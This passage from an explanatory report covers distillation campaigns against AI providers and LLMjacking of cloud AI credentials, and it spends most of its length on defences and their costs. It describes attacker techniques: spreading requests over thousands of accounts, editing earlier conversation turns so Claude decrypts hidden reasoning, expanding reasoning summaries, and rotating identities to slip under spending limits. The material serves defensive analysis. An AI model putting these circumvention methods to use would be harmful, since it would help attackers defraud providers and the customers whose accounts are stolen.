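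A request limit on each account is easy to avoid by spreading requests across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, which a busy coding agent might also send. In another case, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. A limit low enough to block that would also block most honest customers.

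The provider therefore has to work out which accounts act together and apply limits or bans to the whole group. Shared payment cards, synchronised timing and near-identical prompts help identify these accounts. Once linked, Moonshot's accounts would look like one customer sending about 30,000 requests a day. Even group-wide limits or bans may only delay a well-prepared distiller. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

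### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers most want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because a student model can then learn from the steps as well as the result. Google and Anthropic normally show customers only a summary of this reasoning.

Anthropic also returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that a customer's program can send it back with the next message and Claude can continue from it. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print this reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now returns an error if anything before the encrypted reasoning has changed. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it, so a distiller who loses an account cannot easily continue from another.

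Early results look good. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the same reduction from Anthropic as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. These figures come from the company itself, can include only the extraction it detects, and do not show that the models trained on the harvested data got worse.

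Distillers may also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to another US company's leading model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Zhipu's staff had judged the safeguards on those two models to be weaker than Fable's.

Summaries may not protect the reasoning for long, either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack in which a weak model expands each summary into a plausible full version, which need not match the hidden original as long as it teaches the student equally well. The study also found that a defence can appear to work straight after distillation and then fail once the student has had reinforcement learning, so a provider that tests only straight after distillation will overestimate its protection.

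### Spoiling or marking the answers

Another approach is to change the visible text so that people can still use it but a student learns badly from it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the goal as two conditions:

Acc(S) − Acc(S′) > δ

Acc(T) − Acc(T′) ≤ ε

Here S is a student trained on the original text and S′ is one trained on the rewritten text, while T and T′ are the teacher before and after rewriting. Acc is accuracy on a test, δ is a large margin and ε is a small one. The first condition requires the rewriting to lower the student's accuracy by a large margin. The second allows at most a small loss in the teacher's accuracy, so that paying customers still get answers about as accurate as before.

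*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) does this by mixing writing styles in the reasoning. Student models still did worse on school mathematics problems after a program had paraphrased the text. But a determined copier can also give more weight to the most useful examples. When Allouah (2026) let the student do this in *The Distillation Game*, it recovered substantially more ability than the usual tests had suggested, even against the best existing defences. Allouah concludes that strong distillation remains hard to stop.

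Many published tests use a weaker opponent. *DistillGuard* (2026) assumes a copier who asks each question once and trains on the answers unfiltered. A cleverer copier can only do better, so the results are an upper bound on a defence's effectiveness, though the paper calls them a lower bound.

**Watermarks.** A watermark does not prevent copying but may provide evidence of it. The provider secretly divides the vocabulary in half at each step and makes the model slightly favour one half. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of this preference. Suppose 52% of a suspected student's tokens fall in the favoured half, instead of the expected 50%. Over n independent tokens, the result is

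z = (0.52 − 0.50)√n / 0.5

standard deviations above chance. With 10,000 tokens z is 4, which would happen by luck about three times in 100,000. Paraphrasing the answers before training would weaken the trace. Neither Google's February report nor Anthropic's September report lists watermarking among its defences.

### Theft or a broken contract

Google Threat Intelligence Group calls unauthorised distillation intellectual property theft. It also says the practice violates Google's terms of service but does not threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls the theft label "a somewhat loaded position". The companies making the complaint trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

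The objection to the word "attack" is strongest when someone opens an account in their own name, pays for it and trains on the answers, which is a breach of contract. It is much weaker for the campaigns Anthropic describes, which allegedly involved false identities, stolen cards and other companies' keys. Using those would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers. The relayed customer data is also a security failure, although the people harmed were mostly the laboratories' own customers.

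Strict defences also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Developers whose programs shorten long conversations or change tools partway through may have to rewrite them to suit preserved thinking. They can tell the service to drop the affected reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that this can use many more tokens. By its own count, Anthropic's distillation filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests. In September the company resumed charging for certain blocked requests, so honest users might pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

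Researchers have particular reason to worry, because studying a model often means asking it thousands of similar questions. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that Anthropic's filters have tended to flag too much, and that the line between building frontier models and other AI research is blurry. The post is more favourable about Anthropic's practice of sending distillation requests to a weaker model and telling the user. Telling the user gives a distiller some feedback, but it also lets a researcher know that the results came from a different model.

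## Limiting, detecting and stopping unauthorised use

The customer controls most of the settings that could prevent or limit LLMjacking. The table matches these defences to the stages of an attack.

| Stage of the attack | Defence | Evidence that the defence works |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a credential | Key scanning, short-lived credentials, phishing-resistant login | Advised only |
| Testing it | Alarms on small or unusual requests | Advised only |
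| Switching on models | A block for the whole organisation | One incident, in which a weaker obstacle delayed the intruder |
| Gaining wider access | Separate rights to call and to change | Advised only |
| Sending bulk requests | Rate limits | One incident |
| Running up the bill | Spending caps | Providers' descriptions of how the caps work |
| Keeping access | Revoking credentials | Several incidents, partly inferred |

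The evidence from incidents is limited to the unfinished form that delayed CrowdStrike's intruder, the throttling that later cut off the bulk requests, and the Jet Night outages that Google links to revoked keys. Most of the other advice comes from companies that sell cloud services or security products. It makes sense given how the attacks work, but there seems to be no published trial of how much LLMjacking any of it prevents.

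### Making credentials harder to steal

Many API keys begin with a recognisable string, so a program can search code for them. The best time to scan is before a developer's changes leave their computer. A scan of published code must also cover old versions, because a key deleted from the latest version remains in the repository's history. The owner should replace any key that has been public, even briefly, since resellers can start using one within minutes. Scanning does not help against malware that reads keys from the settings files on a developer's machine.

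Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from any kind of leak. Google Cloud told customers on 3 March 2026 that long-lived credentials were one of the leading causes of unauthorised access, according to PPC Land (2026). Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud in late 2025 with access keys that had probably leaked in 2022. Keys that lasted only an hour would have expired long before the intruder used them.

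A stolen credential can still be expensive even if it expires after an hour. Jet Night's supplier ran up charges of about $125,000 an hour. At that rate, a thief who stole a one-hour credential at a random moment would have half an hour left on average, enough to spend $62,500. An intruder inside the machine that requests these credentials can also keep getting new ones. In CrowdStrike's case, the intruder used a permanent key to create a temporary session, so a company gains little by adopting temporary credentials if it leaves its permanent keys active.

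For people, the equivalent measure is phishing-resistant login. A passkey or hardware security key answers each login request with a signature tied to the real site's address, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. OpenAI told members of its programme for cybersecurity professionals in April 2026 that they must switch to one of these, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*

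Phishing-resistant login does not protect active session tokens, such as those UNC6993 collected through its fake website. Google Cloud's recommendations, as listed by IT Brief New Zealand, include device-bound sessions, which reduce that risk by tying the session to one computer. Neither measure helps if a caller persuades the help desk to reset an employee's login, so Google Cloud also advises checking the caller's identity by video or with a manager.

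Mandiant's figures give some support for securing credentials first. Intruders first got in through identity problems in 83% of the incidents Mandiant handled in major cloud and online software services in the second half of 2025. Stolen credentials accounted for 21% of cases, voice phishing for 17% and email phishing for 12%. But most of these intruders wanted data, and only 5% of cases involved hijacking cloud infrastructure for further attacks, so the proportions may differ for LLMjacking.

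In the same report's separate figures for break-ins on Google Cloud, attackers got in through flaws in third-party software in 44.5% of cases and through weak or missing credentials in 27.2%. Even if a company protects every login, attackers can still steal keys stored on an unpatched server.

### Limiting what one credential can do

Larkfield, the invented insurer, needs one model in one region for its claims application. If the application's credential works only for that model and region, a thief cannot use it to call the service's most expensive model. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group recommends separate keys for different models and environments for this reason. Dan Moore of the login-software company FusionAuth told IT Brew that access to each model could also have a time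 limit. The drawback is that developers must ask permission whenever they want to try a new model.

A company should also block model services that it doesn't use, because intruders in several of Mandiant's cases switched on services that had been off. The block works best when set above individual accounts. On Amazon's cloud, for example, central administrators can set a service control policy, which limits what everyone in a member account can do, including that account's own administrators. The intruder in CrowdStrike's case attached an administrator policy to their session, but that policy would not have overridden a central block. Service control policies do not apply to the organisation's management account, so a company should not run applications there.

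The right to call a model should be separate from the right to change anything around it. Changes include:

- creating keys and other identities;
- enabling models or raising their quotas;
- lifting spending caps;
- editing the logs;
- replacing a deployment or fine-tuning a model.

A thief with a call-only credential can still spend money, but only within the limits the owner has set. The few people who need to make changes can log in with a hardware key and receive the extra rights for an hour or two. Keeping these rights separate would also have prevented the tampering in the earlier Azure example.

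### Limits that cover the whole account

A limit on each identity works only if the intruder cannot create more identities. Suppose a company limits each service account to $50 a day. An intruder who creates a new account every minute and uses up its allowance can spend $72,000 in a day without exceeding the limit on any account. This is the "burn and rotate" tactic that Google observed.

Intruders can also spread their requests over existing keys. Suppose a company has 200 keys that each normally cost $10 a day, with an alarm that goes off if any key's daily cost doubles. A reseller who has stolen all of them could add $8 a day to each without triggering the alarm, although the company's total daily cost would rise by 80%, from $2,000 to $3,600. An alarm on the total would catch this if its threshold were below 80%. If the 200 keys belonged to 200 different companies, each company would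 lose only $8 a day, and only the provider could see that the requests were connected.

Some providers set a spending limit for the whole account. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced a monthly maximum across each customer's entire billing account. Google's *Billing* guide sets it at $250 for new paying customers, $2,000 at the next level and from $20,000 to more than $100,000 at the top level. This protects small customers well against a ruinous bill, but it protects large companies much less, because the maximum rises automatically as a customer uses and pays for more.

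Google's adjustable caps are narrower. Each one covers a single service in a single project (a container for related cloud resources), according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. An intruder who can create a new project under the same billing account could spend uncapped money there. A company relying on these caps has to restrict who can create projects and connect them to its billing account, as well as who can create identities.

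A cap also covers only the provider that sets it. Torii, which sells software for managing company subscriptions, points out that Google cannot see what a team spends on Claude. A company with keys for several providers needs a limit at each. A gateway can add up spending across all providers, but a thief with a stolen provider key can bypass it by calling that provider directly.

### What to record

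For each request, the owner should record the time, identity, key, source address, model, region, number of input and output tokens, and any error. The log should also include every change to keys, permissions, quotas and services. Red Canary, a security firm, notes that cloud services usually record administrative changes by default, but that customers often have to switch on logging of ordinary use. An owner who has never checked this setting may see that someone enabled a model but not what they did with it.

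SC Media's *New attack method called LLMjacking reported* mentions attempts to change logging settings as early as May 2024, when LLMjacking was first reported. Unit 42 warns that attackers may also send copies of a victim's logs to their own accounts, which would let them watch the victim's activity. The owner should keep a copy of the logs in a separate account that the application's administrators cannot edit, and set an alert for any change to the logging settings.

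Recording the text of prompts is harder to justify. Prompts show what an intruder wanted, as they did for Sysdig, but Larkfield's prompts describe customers' injuries and include their bank details. Storing them creates another copy that more employees can read and an intruder can steal. None of the warning signs in the next table requires the text, so a company with sensitive prompts can reasonably choose not to record it and rely on the other records. If the company stores prompts, it should delete them after a short period and let very few people read them.

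Recording prompts poses almost no privacy risk in an account that has no legitimate use for language models, because any prompts would be an intruder's. It may also deter some intruders, since careful ones avoid accounts that record prompts.

### Warning signs and false alarms

A single request from a thief can look exactly like a legitimate one. Shivam explains that the speed, frequency and context of many requests reveal the abuse. But every warning sign has an innocent explanation too.

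| Warning sign | Attack stage | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Request limited to a one-token answer | Testing the credential | An application that needs only "yes" or "no" |
| Model service newly enabled | Preparing for use | A team starting a trial |
| New key, service account or administrator | Gaining or keeping access | Software that creates identities automatically |
| New region or model | Bulk use | A new product, or automatic routing by the provider |
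| Small requests at regular intervals | Checking that resold access works | The company's own monitoring |
| Login from an unlikely place | Using a stolen login | A travelling employee, or a private network that hides their location |
| Sudden rise in tokens | Bulk use | A launch, a large batch job or a new coding agent |

The activation of a new AI service is probably the best sign to monitor first, because it is rare and the company can ask who did it. The alert can also come before the expensive requests. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant's advice also begins with changes to AI accounts and services. Google recommends treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security event, according to TechRadar.

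Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* says thieves test keys with one-token requests, but these are a weaker sign. Larkfield's model might answer every claim with one token, meaning "pay" or "investigate", so an alarm on all one-token answers would go off all day. It would be much more useful to limit the alarm to keys that have never produced one-token answers before.

Combining signs helps, but it can still cause false alarms. A new key, a new model and a new region in the same hour could mean an intruder, but a team launching a product would cause the same pattern. The company can tell them apart by comparing the changes with a list of planned work. If nobody on the list can explain the changes, someone should investigate immediately.

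Usage alarms also require the company to know how much use is normal. According to LB.ua, Google's John Hultquist thinks intruders have a particularly good chance of going unnoticed now, because businesses are only starting to work out how heavily they will use AI. A company whose use doubles every month will either get many false alarms or set the threshold so high that a thief can stay below it. Separate thresholds for each application help, because the use of an established claims system is much more predictable than that of a team experimenting with agents.

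A slow thief can escape all of these alarms. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that an intruder who does not automate heavy use might "fly under the radar", while one using two billion tokens a day would probably cause a visible spike. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, that spike would cost the owner $20,000 a day. A thief who used only $20 a day might stay hidden for a year, but the total would be about $7,300. For preventing financial ruin, catching fast theft therefore matters more than catching slow theft. This does not apply if the intruder is also reading the company's data.

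Allan Juma of the security company ESET recommends in ITWeb that security staff as well as the finance department review billing data, because a jump in computing costs may be the first sign of a stolen credential. He says that large South African banks and telecoms companies have become primary targets, but concedes that data from the country is scarce, so the claim is best treated as one vendor's opinion.

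### What a budget alert does

A budget in a cloud account usually only sends a message when costs pass a threshold, although many owners assume that it will stop further spending. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets states that when costs pass the threshold, "your consumption isn't stopped". Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes an alerts-only budget that works the same way, although the customer can write a program that switches off billing for a project when the alert arrives.

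The alert may also arrive long after the spending. Cost data on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, usually takes 8 to 24 hours to appear, and Azure compares it with the budget every 24 hours. Amazon's cloud, AWS, updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can exceed the threshold before the customer receives an alert. Google's detailed cost data usually appears within a day but sometimes takes longer.

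Budget alerts can fail to warn of a theft. AWS sends an alert about actual costs only once per budget period, so if ordinary use passes a monthly threshold on the 20th, a theft on the 25th will not trigger that alert again. Alerts based on forecast costs need about five weeks of past data, so they don't work on a new account. Google's alerts-only budgets subtract discounts and credits by default, so a company with a large promotional credit might get no alert while a thief uses it up.

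AWS also lets a budget trigger an action, such as applying a policy that denies certain permissions. This can stop spending without waiting for a person to act, but it relies on the same delayed data. The policy must also deny the right requests, because one that only blocks people from creating new machines would not stop calls to a model that is already available.

### What a spending cap does

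A true spending cap pauses the service. Google's Gemini API has one for each project, but it takes about 10 minutes to act, and the customer pays for anything spent in that time. Google Cloud's broader caps use quick cost estimates, so they also act sooner than an ordinary budget alert, but Google does not guarantee how soon.

Anyone with the right permission can lift one of these caps, and it will not take effect again that month unless someone raises the amount. Only a few administrators, and no applications, should therefore have permission to manage caps. Moving a project to another billing account also deletes its caps. The caps leave rented machines running, so they would not have stopped the charges for the large machines that one intruder started in a victim's Google Cloud account.

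A spending cap can interrupt legitimate work. An intruder who spends up to Larkfield's limit would also stop Larkfield from processing claims. Putting important applications and experiments in separate projects reduces this risk. Caps can also go wrong without an intruder. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user reported that Google had blocked a project for about 15 hours after it had used only ¥9,089 of its ¥20,000 cap. This is one unverified complaint, but it shows why a business might hesitate to rely on a cap for an essential service.

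Torii reports that OpenAI removed its hard spending caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July, so an owner should check that a cap still exists. They can test that it works by setting a very low one on a spare project.

### What each hour of delay costs

The loss from a theft is roughly the spending rate multiplied by the delay in stopping it, so a fast response can save a lot of money. The next table uses Jet Night's rate of about $125,000 an hour. The rows for budget alerts assume that someone stops the theft the moment the alert arrives.

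| What stops the theft | Delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A cap like the one on Gemini API projects | 10 minutes | About $21,000 |
| An employee who responds to a usage alarm | 1 hour | $125,000 |
| An employee who sees the alarm the next morning | 8 hours | $1 million |
| An AWS budget alert, if the next update is 12 hours away | 12 hours | $1.5 million |
| An Azure budget alert, if both delays are at their longest | 48 hours | $6 million |

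Cutting the delay from eight hours to ten minutes reduces the loss by 98%. Most companies probably couldn't lose as much as the last two figures, because an ordinary account would reach a quota first. Even so, a budget alert is too slow to be the main defence. Cloud monitoring tools can usually count requests and tokens within minutes, so an alarm based on those counts will arrive much sooner than one based on the bill. Google Cloud recommends watching daily changes in cost to decide which services need a cap. This is useful for planning but would miss a theft that lasts an afternoon.

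Another defence is to cap the number of tokens that can be used each minute. Suppose Larkfield's application never uses more than 40,000 tokens a minute, and Larkfield sets a quota of 200,000 to leave room for busy days. At $10 per million tokens, a thief could spend at most $2 a minute, or $120 an hour. Even if nobody noticed for 48 hours, the loss would be at most $5,760, which is less than Larkfield would lose by responding within ten minutes but having no quota.

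The calculation holds only if the thief has a single quota, but providers often set a separate one for each model and region. If 20 models were available in 10 regions, each with the same quota and price, the thief could spend $24,000 an hour. The intruder CrowdStrike described sent requests to many models and regions. Restricting the permitted models and regions therefore limits the bill as much as the quota does. The owner must also prevent the application's credential from being used to request a higher quota.

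### Cutting off the intruder

The owner should first revoke the stolen credential at the provider. Replacing it in the application's settings is not enough, because the old key works until the provider disables it, according to menow.fr's *Des accès à l’IA volés puis revendus*. Temporary sessions the intruder has already created may also stay valid after the original key is revoked. Red Canary gives an example policy that can block a suspicious identity by name.

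Blocking all model calls from the account for a short time is safer if the owner does not yet know which credential the intruder is using, or if the charges are rising quickly. This also interrupts legitimate work, so the company should decide in advance who can order it. Responders sometimes prefer to study an intruder before revealing that they have noticed, but this makes sense only when the theft is slow. At Jet Night's rate, every five minutes of watching would cost more than $10,000.

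The owner then has to find everything the intruder added. One of Google's intruders disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills, so a plausible name doesn't show that an account is legitimate. The logs should show every identity, key, permission, firewall rule, machine and model service that anyone created or changed after the first suspicious event. The search should also cover gateways and the provider keys they store. The owner should first save the logs and a copy of the settings as evidence, then confirm each change with the employee responsible and remove any that nobody can explain.

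The company should next check whether the intruder altered a model. This is unlikely if the stolen credential could only call models and the logs show that the intruder gained no other rights. If the credential could change models, the company should look for new fine-tuning jobs, replaced deployments and edited standing instructions. If it holds a model's files, it can compare their hashes with those recorded before the intrusion. On a hosted service, it can compare each deployment's model name, version and creation date with its own records. If it finds a difference it can't explain, the safest course is to redeploy the approved version. Larkfield would also have to review the claims that the suspect model had assessed.

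The company may also have legal duties. In South Africa, for example, an organisation must notify the regulator and the people affected if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an unauthorised person has accessed personal information. A thief whose key could only call the model may have seen no personal information, but one who could read stored prompts probably did. Records of what each credential could access help the company judge whether the thief saw personal information.

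The owner should also dispute the bill as early as possible, even though the total may keep rising for a day or more because of the billing delay. A useful claim would include the times of the unauthorised requests, the credential and network addresses involved, and the time the owner revoked access. It should also show how the requests differed from normal use. Google Cloud advises customers to keep their security and billing contacts up to date, so that its warnings reach someone who can act on them. A provider may be less willing to forgive charges that continued after it sent a warning.

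Unit 42 considers a refund very unlikely. Google's terms for spending caps also make the customer responsible for costs that build up before a cap takes effect.
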